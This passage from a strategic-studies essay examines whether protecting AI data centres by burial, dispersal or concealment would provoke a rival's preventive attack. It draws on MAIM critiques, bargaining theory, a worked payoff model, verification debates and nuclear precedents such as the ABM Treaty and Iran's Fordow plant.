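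How afraid China is also matters. If it valued an American setback at 12 instead of 4, a quarter of that would be 3, and an attack with a downside of 2 would be worth making even against a protected site. Protection therefore makes attack pointless only for a moderately frightened rival. For a very frightened one, it makes each attack less effective, which may lead the rival to plan a larger attack. Mazarr's argument depends on moderate fear, which he can assume because he forecasts gradual change. Rideout relies on a similar forecast.

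It therefore matters whether the proposals intend resilience to be reciprocal. Rideout is advice to one government, but it draws on a history in which crises became less intense once both superpowers had survivable forces. Mazarr says he wants each side to be confident that the other could not suddenly impose its will. But the hiding, hardening and dispersal he describes protect the American AI industry, and his plan for continued investment aims to keep the United States from falling decisively behind. One test of reciprocity is whether Washington would be pleased to learn that China had moved its largest training runs into mountains. By the logic of the Cold War precedent, it should be at least partly relieved.

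Stronger protection for its own nuclear forces may reassure China more than any protection of data centres. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that states could harden their nuclear systems enough to keep a credible second strike without leading in AI. If Chinese leaders were confident of that, they would be less likely to see an American superintelligence as the end of their independence, and they would have less reason to attack the project. The kind of countermeasures that Frelinger and Mueller recommend to the United States would have a similar effect if China adopted them. A rival is therefore reassured largely by its own resilience, to which American hardening contributes little directly. The United States can contribute by showing restraint, for example by not using its AI to hunt for Chinese submarines.

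### Whether sabotage would work anyway

If sabotage would not stop an AI project, a rival loses little when the project is protected. The main critics of MAIM offer several reasons to think sabotage would not stop a project, and Hendrycks and Khoja have answered most of them.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argued that a state loses about as much by halting a project as by having it sabotaged. They also doubted that a saboteur would know when to act. As Mazarr summarises their argument, there is no obvious threshold at which to attack, and intelligence on a rival's progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Each side would study the other with near-paranoid intensity, and an attack could come far too early. They warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr adds that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without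 using nuclear weapons.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely. They reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence itself, and that MAIM would reduce them through clearer warnings, inspections and gradual escalation. This is a fair answer to the charge that MAIM creates the risk, but the same dangers would remain under the alternatives. If states are inclined to attack early whatever doctrine anyone adopts, a state that hardens its sites without offering reassurance will face the same nervous rival with fewer ways to calm it. However, protection is most useful against a mistaken or premature attack, because an attack that achieves little is easier to forgive than one that destroys a national programme.

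In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, concludes that sabotage would delay a project without denying the builder its goal. He reports seeing much the same in tabletop exercises. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice tampering before the run ended and could return to the last good saved version. Malicious code that destroys hardware would have to work on different types of chip run by different organisations, and operators could stop it by switching off the power. Even Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the machines it could have reached. Missiles and drones would also have trouble covering enough targets.

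How much a delay helps the lagging state depends partly on whether the leader retaliates. If the leader is six months ahead and an attack delays it by three, the lagging state has halved the gap. If the leader then delays its rival by three months, the gap is back to six and both have been set back. The lagging state benefits only if it can sabotage more effectively than the leader can, or if it can use the time for something else, such as negotiating or preparing its defences.

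Abecassis thinks the threat of delay is too weak to deter a state that hopes for world dominance or fears subjugation, so MAIM would have to rely on the more dangerous threat of punishment. He acknowledges, though, that risk-averse leaders might hold back from a very large investment with a high chance of failing, even if the possible prize seemed to justify it.

He also argues that the proposal is circular. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the threat of a maiming attack gives states the leverage to demand inspections. But a state can make a convincing threat only if it can tell when a rival has crossed the line, and for that it needs the inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can begin with what states can already do through spying and sabotage, and expand to include verification later. They add that threats need not be precise to work, noting that American generals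 have hinted at nuclear retaliation for severe cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and that nobody has tested exactly where the limit lies. This example shows that a vague threat can deter a dramatic act such as shutting down a power grid, but it is less clear that one could deter thousands of small improvements in software.

Abecassis worries that an intelligence recursion could be over before a rival noticed it. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that most projections allow months to years, which would leave time for sabotage, and that states could agree on earlier limits if there were too little time. Abecassis's evidence does little to weaken their more modest claim that MAIM can be useful without stopping a determined builder, since sabotage can still slow the builder and show the saboteur's resolve. Hardening weakens that claim more, because a builder unaffected by early attacks gets no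 warning from them.

Abecassis's evidence supports the view that attack is fairly pointless, but instead of resilience he proposes that states set limits much earlier, on making advanced chips or concentrating computing power, so that no one develops advanced AI at all. These limits require AI capacity that outsiders can find and, if necessary, disable. A state that dispersed its chips would therefore frustrate his plan, just as it frustrates MAIM.

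Those who argue both that sabotage hardly works and that the United States should protect itself against it also face a problem. If sabotage is already hopeless, hardening takes nothing from China and should not alarm it, but the protection is also worth little. If sabotage would work today, hardening makes the United States safer but takes an option away from China. It is therefore hard to maintain, without qualifying either claim, that hardening is harmless to rivals and valuable to its owner. The two claims are most compatible when the threats differ, for instance when a measure stops terrorists, criminals or a panicked minor power but would not have stopped a superpower.

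### Protected sites that a rival can still see

Mazarr wants governments to know more about each other's AI and to offer assurances, yet he lists hiding and concealing among the ways to protect AI facilities. Concealment leaves rivals knowing less. Air defences around a declared data centre make it harder to attack but still let a rival watch its size and power supply. If the owner hides the site, the rival's officials have to guess how advanced the project is, and any attack they plan will have to cover every place it might be.

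*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article in the defence publication *War on the Rocks*, uses the history of arms control to show how hard it is to combine protection with openness. In 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while Washington wanted seven. Inspections could reassure each side, because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but they also gave each side a chance to spy. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that most needed inspectors.

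Daley, an AI officer and professor at Western University in Canada, takes one explanation from the scholars Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, which is that the access that lets a state check its rival's compliance may also reveal weaknesses it could exploit in war. How bad this is depends on the technology. Missile silos are large, fixed and easy to recognise from a distance, but an inspector has to get close to a fermenter to tell whether it is making beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Daley places data centres between the two, because their buildings and power lines are visible but the same chips can serve shopping websites, permitted research and military programmes.

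A monitor checking that a training run stayed below an agreed size might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how heavily they are used. The answers could show how quickly the country can mobilise computing power and where its bottlenecks lie. At a hardened site, this information is much of what an attacker would need, and inspectors in the tunnels would also see where the power and cooling come in. The more the owner has spent on protection, the more it therefore has to lose from inspection, unless it believes the other side's promise not to attack.

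One solution is to show inspectors only what they need. Daley calls this "filterability": the owner should be able to prove compliance without giving away the rest, and check what the inspectors collected and kept. Some chips might use cryptography to certify how they had been used without revealing the details of the training. Daley regards it as conjecture that this could withstand a hostile state. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) is more optimistic about verifying AI that relies on thousands of specialised chips. It suggests that preparation could reduce the foreseeable difficulties to levels that nuclear arms control managed successfully. This would include developing secure, affordable ways to check hardware without exposing secrets, and setting up an initial system, even an incomplete one, that governments could extend quickly once they had the will.

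Remote observation avoids some of the problems of on-site inspection. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* proposes verifying nuclear forces by satellite and other remote sensing, and cites SALT II, the 1979 arms agreement, which relied largely on each side's own means of observation. Satellites could probably also follow the construction of a hardened data centre, along with its power lines and cooling. They could not show what the computers were doing, and they might miss a network of small sites in ordinary office parks. A rival may therefore find a few heavily defended sites less alarming than many inconspicuous ones, even if the dispersed network is no more capable.

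Concealment can be partial. The superpowers counted the missile launchers on each other's submarines without knowing where the boats were at sea. An AI equivalent might declare the total number of advanced chips and every large training run, but keep the location of some chips secret. Daley's test case is close to the declaration half of this. The United States and China would declare any training run above a set size in advance and let a joint body check records against chip inventories. This would warn a rival without giving it a list of targets. The comparison with submarines is imperfect because developers can split a run among several firms or countries, and more efficient methods can produce a dangerous model from a run below the limit.

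A rival could learn something from whether a builder accepts such monitoring that it could not learn from hardening alone. Daley expects both states to want warning when neither thinks a small lead will last. A leader that expects a lasting monopoly has little reason to join, since warning would let others respond. A state that buried its data centres but still declared its training runs would be giving up surprise, which a state bidding for dominance would want to keep.

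Some officials would still be suspicious. Daley recalls that opponents of a full test ban warned that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but its difficulty was uncertain, and opponents assumed the easiest case. Likewise, someone who distrusts an inspected tunnel can always imagine a second one behind it. If rivals then demand more access, the owner worries more about spying and restricts access further, which increases the doubt. Daley recommends joint technical tests before governments settle their positions. Scientists from several countries ran such tests for two decades before the later comprehensive test ban, though Daley thinks AI would need much shorter cycles.

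Daley notes that a monitor who discovers a forbidden run after the developer has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning. If the site is well protected, even a rival warned halfway through the run may be able only to protest. Protected sites would therefore need earlier and more continuous monitoring than exposed ones, but their owners have the strongest reasons to refuse it.

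## A model of the rival's choice to attack now, wait or attack more widely

A government that cannot see inside a rival's protected site must still decide whether to attack it. War harms both sides, so the two governments should be able to find a settlement that each prefers to fighting. Political scientists have asked what prevents such settlements, and their answers explain why an announcement about tunnels or duplicate sites could lead to an attack.

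### Why states fight over power they have not yet lost

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, finds two main reasons why sensible governments might fail to reach such a settlement. The first is private information. Each side knows its own strength and resolve better than the other does, and can gain by misrepresenting them in bargaining. The second is a commitment problem. Both sides can see a bargain that suits them, but one will later have a reason to break it, and no higher authority can enforce it.

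Preventive war is a commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger might promise to make only modest demands later, to avoid being attacked while it is still weak. But once it is stronger, it can demand more and get it. The declining state foresees this and compares a war now with the settlement it would get later. In Fearon's account, it fears a future attack less than "the peace it will have to accept". War can follow even if neither side misjudges the other and the growing state is not especially greedy.

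The size of the shift has to be weighed against the damage of fighting, and Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a simple condition for this. Let d be the share of the disputed value that a war would destroy, and Δ the coming rise in the growing state's chance of winning. If both states care enough about the future, the declining state prefers to fight now when

Δ(1 − d) > d.

Suppose a war would destroy a fifth of the value at stake, and the growing state's chance of winning is about to rise from 50% to 80%. Fighting now leaves the declining state with 40% of the original value on average, while a settlement after the shift leaves it with 36%, so it fights. If the war would destroy half the value, the declining state would not fight, however large the shift.

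That ceiling seems to rule out preventive war between nuclear powers, but it depends on what the declining state could still do later. In Powell's model, the stronger state leaves the weaker one a share because war would still be destructive. A state that expected to lose all means of hurting the winner could not count on a share, so it would have much more reason to fight while it could. Fearon returned to this question in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), and doubts that AGI would leave a nuclear state in that position. A nuclear state with well-organised forces could keep its deterrent by using decoys, isolated networks and other means of delivery, and could answer coercion on a vital matter by raising the risk of nuclear war. He concludes that AGI would give its owner only limited leverage over the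 United States or China.

In Powell's account, the speed of a shift in power matters as much as its size. He links several kinds of war to large, rapid shifts, including wars over territory that is itself a source of strength. In Fearon's model of bargaining over such territory, states never fight if each small gain in territory brings only a small gain in strength, because they can keep adjusting the terms. A sudden jump in strength can make bargaining fail, although Powell finds that the jump has to be fairly large if fighting destroys a fixed share of the prize. By analogy, the two sides have time to adjust to protection that grows a little each year, but not to a set of tunnels that all open in one month.

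Powell finds the same mechanism in preemptive attacks. A state that keeps talking when it could strike first gives its enemy the chance to strike first, which amounts to a shift in power. The incentive for a maiming attack is therefore much the same whether strategists call it preemptive or preventive. The distinction may still matter in law. Karl Mueller of RAND, in another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, notes that a preemptive war may be legal but a merely preventive one usually is not.

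The historical record only partly supports the theory. Fearon thinks preventive motives are more common than preemptive ones, and cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. In Fearon's own example, German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russian power, which made them more willing to risk a general war. But they also seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, so he does not think the preventive motive alone produced the war.

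A growing state can sometimes escape the problem by giving away part of its new strength. Fearon sees this in the old European practice of compensation, in which a state that gained territory let others make matching gains. An AI leader might similarly hand over model weights or chips. Powell's analysis suggests it would have to do so early, because a state can credibly promise only what it will still have reason to give once it is stronger. Rivals would therefore have little reason to believe a promise to share superintelligence after it is built. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence, concludes that commitment problems add more to the danger of war than private information does.

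Fearon and Powell mostly assume that both sides can see the coming shift in power. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that the biggest shifts usually come from a decision to arm, which a rival may not see. If the rival could see the decision, the threat of preventive war would deter the state from arming. If it could not, the state might be tempted to arm in secret and present the result as an accomplished fact, and a rival that knew this might attack on inconclusive evidence. Debs and Monteiro apply this argument to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. They also conclude that the more effective preventive attacks are, the more likely they are to hit states that were not arming, which is troubling for MAIM.

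### Attacking now or waiting

A worked example with invented numbers combines the coming shift with the rival's uncertainty about the builder's aims. A rival believes with probability q = 0.5 that a large AI project is a bid for dominance. If it is and it succeeds, the rival loses L = 100. An attack would stop the project with probability p = 0.8, but the rival would lose C = 20 by attacking, whatever the project's aim. Payoffs are measured as improvements over doing nothing.

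Attacking now is worth pqL − C, which comes to 40 − 20 = 20. If the rival waits, suppose that it learns for certain, and in time, whether the project is a bid. It will then attack only a real bid, and only if the attack is still worth its cost. Waiting is therefore worth

q × the larger of 0 and (later p × L − C).

If the project stays as vulnerable as it was, the expected payoff from waiting is half of (80 − 20), or 30. That is 10 more than the payoff from attacking now, because a rival that attacks now loses 20 even if the project is harmless, which it is half the time.

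Now suppose the builder announces that it is hardening the project, but the work will take another two years. An attack today still succeeds 80% of the time and is still worth 20. An attack after completion would succeed only 20% of the time, so it would be worth 20 − 20 = 0 even if a bid were certain. Waiting is now worth nothing, so the rival prefers to attack at once. The project has not become more threatening, but the rival's chance of stopping it later has fallen. Much weaker protection would have the same effect, because with these numbers the rival prefers to attack at once if the later chance of success will be anything below 60%.

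If the hardening is already finished when the builder reveals it, an attack now succeeds only 20% of the time and is worth 10 − 20 = −10, so the rival does nothing. The same rival would attack if the builder revealed the same hardening before finishing it.

These results follow from a fairly general condition. If a rival that was certain it faced a bid would do at least as well by attacking later as by not attacking, then attacking now is better than waiting when q × (p now − p later) × L is greater than (1 − q) × C. The left side is what the rival loses by waiting while its chance of success declines. The right side is the loss it avoids by not attacking a harmless project. The condition is close to Powell's but adds the risk of a mistaken attack.

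Suppose the rival can choose between the narrow attack considered so far and a wider one against every known site and the power stations and chip supplies behind them. The wider attack succeeds 60% of the time even against a hardened project, but launching it lowers the rival's payoff by 35. At q = 0.5 it is worth 30 − 35 = −5 today, so the rival would not choose it yet. Once the rival is certain of a bid, the wider attack is worth 60 − 35 = 25 against a hardened project, while the narrow one is worth 0. Against a vulnerable project the narrow attack is worth 60, and the wider one would have to succeed more than 95% of the time to do better.

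| State of the project (q = 0.5) | Narrow attack now | Wait, with only the narrow attack later | Wait, with the wider attack also available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays vulnerable | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Hardening announced but unfinished | 20 | 0 | 12.5 |
| Hardening already finished | −10 | 0 | 12.5 |

In the last column, finished hardening still prevents an immediate attack, but if the rival later becomes certain of a bid, it starts a larger and worse war than it would have started against a vulnerable project. Hardening makes war much less attractive to the rival overall, lowering its best prospect from 30 to 12.5, but does not make war impossible. Readers who share Mazarr's doubt that a rival could hit hundreds of targets without nuclear weapons would give the wider attack a lower chance of success, and below 35% it is no longer worth making.

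The option of a wider attack also makes the rival more willing to wait. Without it, the rival attacks immediately when hardening is unfinished if it thinks a bid is more than 25% likely. With it, the threshold rises to about 36%, because the rival could still attack more widely later. This is consistent with Fearon's point that a declining state able to commit itself to fight later would keep its bargaining power and would not need to fight now. The threat of a wide attack can therefore reduce the danger while the tunnels are under construction and increase it once they are complete.

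### What the announcement does to the estimate

The value of q should itself change when a builder hardens its sites. Start with a rival that thinks a bid for dominance 20% likely. If 80% of dominance projects harden and only 20% of other projects do, Bayes' rule gives

q = (0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.5.

The sums above use that value, and at that value unfinished hardening provokes an attack. If 80% of the other projects also harden, for ordinary reasons such as crime or bad weather, the announcement carries no information and q stays at 0.2. Attacking now is then worth 16 − 20 = −4. The rival's window to attack is closing just as fast as before, but the rival does not attack, because there is a four in five chance that the project is harmless.

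With the other numbers unchanged and only the narrow attack available, announcing unfinished hardening provokes an attack if fewer than 60% of ordinary projects harden. If the wider attack is available later, the threshold drops to 35%. A builder has little control over the share of projects that harden, because it depends on what every other data centre owner does. Announcing protection becomes safer as protection becomes normal, so a government worried about provoking an attack might do better to press for industry-wide security standards than to explain its own motives.

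Staying exposed can also reassure a rival, though again only if hardening is uncommon. With the 80% and 20% rates, a project that does not harden should lower the rival's estimate of a bid from 20% to about 6%. If projects harden at the same rate whether or not their owners plan a bid, the rival learns nothing about an owner's intentions from an exposed project. Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, includes deliberate vulnerability among the ways to reassure a rival, and warns that a state cannot maximise both this kind of reassurance and protection. He also doubts that rivals would readily give up their suspicions, since foreign audiences can nearly always find some action that fits what they already believe. In the example, a rival that starts out thinking a bid 60% likely will still think so if hardening is completely uninformative, and unfinished hardening will still provoke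 it.

The rival's choice depends on its own beliefs, even if they are wrong. Officials in Beijing might assume that American companies protect their sites only when Washington tells them to, and so greatly underestimate the rate of ordinary hardening. Mueller similarly argues that stability around AGI depends less on how fast the technology advances than on what leaders expect from it.

### When a builder would choose to disclose

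The example suggests that a builder should say nothing until its protection is finished. Research on military secrets is relevant to whether it would keep quiet. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) describes a trade-off between using a capability to impress an adversary and keeping it effective. A new tank works just as well after the enemy has heard of it, but some capabilities, such as a way of disabling missiles through a software flaw, may stop working as soon as the enemy learns enough to fix the flaw. In the 1960s the United States could track Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret. When a spy ring told the Soviets, they took countermeasures, and American trackers needed years to recover part of their lost ability.

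Green and Long suggest that officials consider whether a capability is unique and how easily the adversary could counter it. In 1983 the Reagan administration revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air-defence communications, to show that Moscow was lying about shooting down a Korean airliner. The method was useful but replaceable, and the Soviet air-defence forces would probably be slow to change their procedures. Around the same time, according to East German intelligence sources, the Americans kept secret a programme for jamming Soviet command systems, which the Soviets could have countered fairly easily. Green and Long's *Conceal or Reveal* (2020) similarly concludes that in long peacetime rivalries, states are more likely to signal a capability that they could duplicate, and when they doubt that the adversary can respond.

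Most physical hardening is more like the tank. A hundred metres of rock protects a data centre whether or not an enemy knows about it, and a better bomb takes years to develop. Builders can therefore announce finished tunnels without losing much protection. But an enemy that learns the locations of duplicate sites in ordinary buildings can add them to its list of targets. On this reasoning a state should be more willing to disclose burial than dispersal, so rivals will tend to know more about burial, which worries them less.

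Green and Long also describe a middle course, in which a state shows what a capability can do but not how it works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets know that its stealth aircraft were hard to detect, and apparently fed them misleading technical details. A CIA assessment in 1988 found no evidence that the Soviets had developed an effective countermeasure. Holmes (2020), reviewing Green and Long's article in *Article Review 145*, agrees that a government can display an ability while keeping back the technical data. An AI developer could likewise announce that it has working copies of a model at several sites without naming the sites.

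An enemy may not believe such an announcement without proof, and the proof may help it find a countermeasure. Fearon describes this problem in the 1904 war between Japan and Russia. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win and refused to compromise. The Japanese chief of staff, who had much better intelligence about both armies, thought the chances were even if Japan attacked at once. Japan could not have persuaded Russia by simply describing its own strength, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder.

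Doubt about whether hardening is finished has a similar effect. Suppose q is still 0.5, and the rival thinks the protection already works with probability r and otherwise will work soon. Attacking now is then worth 20 − 30r, so the rival will attack unless it thinks the protection is more than two-thirds likely to be complete. A government therefore runs a serious risk if it boasts too early, or if it finishes the work but cannot prove it. Holmes recalls that Soviet warships, which carried their missiles and guns in full view, looked more formidable than American ships, which were better designed but kept their missiles inside the hull. Onlookers may likewise be more impressed by a mountain with a guarded entrance than by a better-protected network they cannot see.

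Secrecy during construction can also provoke an attack, a danger that Debs and Monteiro identify. Suppose the builder announces nothing, but the rival thinks there is a probability h that the builder is hardening the site in secret and will reveal it once finished. Waiting is then worth only 30 × (1 − h), since the rival may find that its opportunity has gone. At q = 0.5, the rival attacks now if h is above one third. Saying nothing until the work is finished protects one builder for a while, but if rivals come to expect this, they become more suspicious of every project they cannot see into.

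This gives a rival some reason to read early disclosure charitably. A builder seeking dominance has the most to lose from an attack during construction and should be the most eager to hide its plans, while a company that wants planning permission or praise from its customers may announce its plans years ahead. Suppose that 20% of dominance projects and 40% of ordinary ones would announce hardening before finishing it. An announcement should then lower the rival's estimate of the probability that a project is a bid for dominance from 20% to about 11%, making an attack unattractive. The inference works only if the builder understood that announcing was dangerous. It may also fail if a builder seeking dominance announces early to look innocent, although that builder would have to risk an attack on an unfinished site.

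### Late warnings, cheap attacks and retaliation

In the example, waiting has an advantage only because the rival learns the truth in time. If the rival puts the probability of learning in time at s, waiting on a vulnerable project is worth 30s, which is better than attacking only if s is above two thirds. If an intelligence recursion could be over before anyone outside noticed it, waiting would look poor even if nobody had hardened anything. Daley's monitor also learns too late, discovering a forbidden run only after the developer has copied the model. Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks that the long, ambiguous period before AGI is the most dangerous one, and that a faster and more transparent race might be safer. The example supports her on transparency but less clearly on speed, because a faster race also gives a rival less time to learn anything.

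Hardening can also reduce s, because good network security keeps out spies as well as saboteurs. Inspections could raise s again, but if q = 0.5 and the narrow attack is the rival's only option, a higher s would not make waiting more valuable once the window has closed. Waiting would keep some value if a later attack on a proven bid were still worthwhile despite the protection.

What a rival loses by attacking matters as much as its chance of success. Mueller warns that denial fails if an attacker loses little by trying, even when the attack will probably fail. Suppose the rival loses 5 instead of 20 by launching a covert cyberattack, which has a 20% chance of stopping a well-hardened project. The attack is worth 5 now and 7.5 if the rival waits for certainty, so the finished protection gives the rival a reason to wait but doesn't remove its motive to attack. Mueller adds that partial defences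 may be of little use, since an enemy can choose whichever point is unprotected. The relevant p is then the highest among all the available methods, and a data centre under a mountain may still be easy to stop by attacking its power line.

In the example, C includes the risk of retaliation. The expected cost of a nuclear exchange could easily exceed 80, the most that an attack with an 80% chance of success could gain. The rival would then never attack, and hardening would be irrelevant to its decision. Retaliation might also be more likely if the attack fails, because the builder still has its project and now has a grievance. Suppose an attack costs 10, and a failed one brings retaliation that costs the rival a further 50. With an 80% chance of success, the total expected cost is still 20. With a 20% chance it is 50, so an attack on finished hardening at q = 0.5 is worth −40 instead of −10.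 Threatening to retaliate for failed attacks therefore strengthens finished protection considerably but does almost nothing for a half-built site.

L is probably the most disputed number in the model. An attack on a vulnerable project at q = 0.5 is worth making only if L is above 50. If Fearon is right that nuclear weapons would limit what an AGI owner could extort, L might be 40. The attack would then be worth −4, and even unfinished hardening would not provoke one. L would be lower still if China could keep stealing American models, as Delaney suggests, or if Beijing expected to make better use of AGI than the Americans, as Mueller says it might.

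The example also leaves out the builder's reactions, though the builder is presumably watching the rival too. A builder that expects a rival to attack any proven bid may decide not to make one, which is the result MAIM aims for. This would lower q for vulnerable projects without any announcement, and finished hardening would remove that restraint. The builder might also attack. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out the variables that affect the danger of preventive war over AGI, and Mueller cites their work when he notes that a state that already has AGI might strike to preserve its lead. A rival that fears this has a second reason to watch for hardening, since a state preparing to strike first would want its own data centres to survive retaliation.

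## Nuclear precedents: missile defence, Fordow and Yongbyon

Governments have faced versions of this choice over nuclear weapons, and their memoranda, speeches and later recollections show how officials interpreted a rival's protective measures. Three cases differ in what the owner protected and how it became known: the missile defences of the 1960s, Iran's buried plant at Fordow, and a centrifuge hall that North Korea showed to an American scientist in 2010. The cases help explain how each reading arises, but not how often hardening leads to an attack. In each of them, something besides the protection also affected the rival's choice.

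### Shields over cities and silos

In the mid-1960s the Soviet Union was building a missile defence around Moscow. Soviet leaders had boasted about such defences for years, but Washington relied on its own intelligence for the details. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* reported that the Soviet Union was deploying missiles in hardened silos faster than the previous year's intelligence estimate had forecast. The memorandum also described the Moscow system and another kind, being deployed elsewhere, that might also be able to stop missiles. American analysts later concluded that this other system was for shooting down aircraft.

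Officials in Washington thus had to interpret both harder silos for Soviet missiles and a possible missile defence over Soviet cities. The Pentagon paid for decoys and for missiles that each carried several warheads, partly in case the Soviet defence grew. This matches the third reading of the hypothetical tunnels, in which a rival plans a larger attack without launching one. If a defence stops one warhead in five, an attacker that wants 1,000 to arrive has to send 1,250. If the defence then turns out not to work, all 1,250 arrive, and the defender is worse off than if it had built nothing.

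At a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, McNamara tried to persuade Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, that missile defences were destabilising. Kosygin was "bemused", according to the National Security Archive (2021). Earlier that year he had argued in public that missile defences save lives and do not cause an arms race.

Three months later, McNamara told Americans that a heavy missile defence across the United States would strongly motivate the Soviets to add enough offensive forces to cancel it out, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's press release of his speech, *18 September 1967* (1967). He then announced a lighter system, directed at China. In August, Walt Rostow, the president's national security adviser, had pointed out in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson* (1967) that this system would also protect American Minuteman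 missiles "to a significant degree" against a Soviet attack. A Soviet planner could therefore see it as a defence of cities against China, a defence of missiles against the Soviet Union, or the first stage of the heavy system that McNamara had just argued against. President Nixon removed some of the doubt in 1969, when he moved the planned sites away from cities and towards missile fields.

The preamble to the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), between the United States and the Soviet Union, states that limits on missile defences would help curb the race in offensive weapons and lower the risk of nuclear war. According to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*, each side could defend two areas, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. A later protocol cut this to one area.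 The Soviet Union kept its defences around Moscow, and the United States chose a missile field in North Dakota but shut the site down soon after finishing it.

Neither the treaty nor the Interim Agreement on offensive weapons, signed at the same time, stopped the two sides from strengthening their silos. The Interim Agreement limited the total number of launchers (U.S. Department of State, 1972) but not the concrete around each one, and both countries went on hardening their silos through the 1970s.

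MAIM's proponents cite the treaty as a precedent for agreeing not to fortify data centres, but its terms only partly support this. The superpowers did agree to limit the protection of their people. The Soviet government also went from Kosygin's puzzlement to a signed limit in five years, which suggests that states can come to accept a rule that at first sounds absurd. However, the treaty left each side largely free to protect its weapons, so it supports a ban on hardening only if a data centre is more like a city than a missile silo.

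The exposure under the ABM Treaty was also different, since a state that left its AI projects unprotected under MAIM would have to expect sabotage in peacetime, at a moment its rival chose. The treaty limited large radars and interceptor launchers, which satellites could watch through years of construction. Inspectors would find it much harder to count improvements in network security.

President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and it did so on 13 June 2002. Within days, work began in Alaska on a test site that the treaty had banned. Russia had six months' warning and made no threat to stop the construction by force. Its first response, the day after the withdrawal, was to declare that it was no longer bound by START II, a 1993 agreement that would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. President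 Vladimir Putin had called the American decision a mistake but said that it did not threaten Russia's security. Weeks before the withdrawal, he had signed another treaty to reduce deployed warheads.

In 2018 Putin unveiled new weapons, including a glider meant to evade interceptors, and presented them as Russia's answer to the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. That fits McNamara's prediction, although Russia may have wanted the weapons anyway. Russia's calm reaction in 2002 is a poor guide to how rivals would react over AI, because a few dozen American interceptors could not have stopped well over a thousand warheads. Russia could still retaliate, whereas MAIM's proponents fear a superintelligence that would take that ability away.

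### Fordow and the "zone of immunity"

On 25 September 2009 the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that Iran was secretly building a uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, a little for reactor fuel and much more for bombs. Iran had told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, about the plant only days earlier, apparently because it had learned that Western governments knew. The plant had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, but none were running yet.

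Iran's rivals had therefore discovered the hardening before it was finished, which is the most dangerous time if rivals fear losing their chance to attack. The three governments chose to publish what they knew and used it to win support for inspections and sanctions. Enrichment began at Fordow around the turn of 2012, and Israeli officials argued most openly in those years about a last chance to attack.

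Ehud Barak, Israel's defence minister, used the phrase "zone of immunity" for the point beyond which an Israeli attack would no longer work. He meant dispersal as well as the mountain at Fordow, with which journalists often linked the phrase. In a CNN interview reported in The Forward's *Iran Only Year Away From Bomb*, he said that Iran was approaching the zone by adding redundancy and spreading its programme over more sites "with many more hidden elements". He said the world probably had three quarters of a year to act. Foreign Policy's *What's new in the latest speculation over Israel attacking Iran* (2012), summarising an article by the Israeli journalist Ronen Bergman, adds accumulated knowledge, which no bomb could remove, along with materials and equipment.

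Bergman's article, as reproduced in Small Wars Journal's *Will Israel Attack Iran?* (2012), also listed the questions that Barak thought Israel had to answer before attacking. Could Israel cause severe damage and a major delay, and withstand the counterattack? Did it have support, especially from the United States? Had everything else failed, and if so, was this the last opportunity? Israel's reasoning thus included the chance of success, the harm an attack could bring on Israel and the value of waiting, much as a formal model would.

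However, the window was closing only for Israel. The blog War in Middle East (2012) reposted an interview from August of that year in which an unnamed Israeli "decision maker", whom the blog took to be Barak, said that Iran was not yet close to immunity from the Americans, who had much larger bombers and bombs and could strike repeatedly. The Jewish Press (2012) quotes the *Daily Telegraph* on Barak's fear that a fortified Fordow would leave Israel unable to deal with the threat alone and force it to trust others. The same hardening can therefore close the window for a weaker state years before it closes for a stronger one, which gives the weaker state a reason to attack early or press its ally to act.

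Barak told his biographers on tape that Israel's plans to strike Iran had fallen through three times between 2010 and 2012, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Israel abuzz over reports that attacks on Iran were planned, abandoned* (2015). He said that the army's chief of staff had judged his forces unready, two ministers had balked, and a joint exercise with American troops had got in the way. Israel's top leaders therefore apparently believed the closing-window reading, but it was not enough to persuade the rest of the government. Barak's public deadlines are weaker evidence of that belief, because warnings of an Israeli strike also helped to persuade other governments to impose sanctions. The deadlines passed without an attack, and by November 2012 he was backing away from them.

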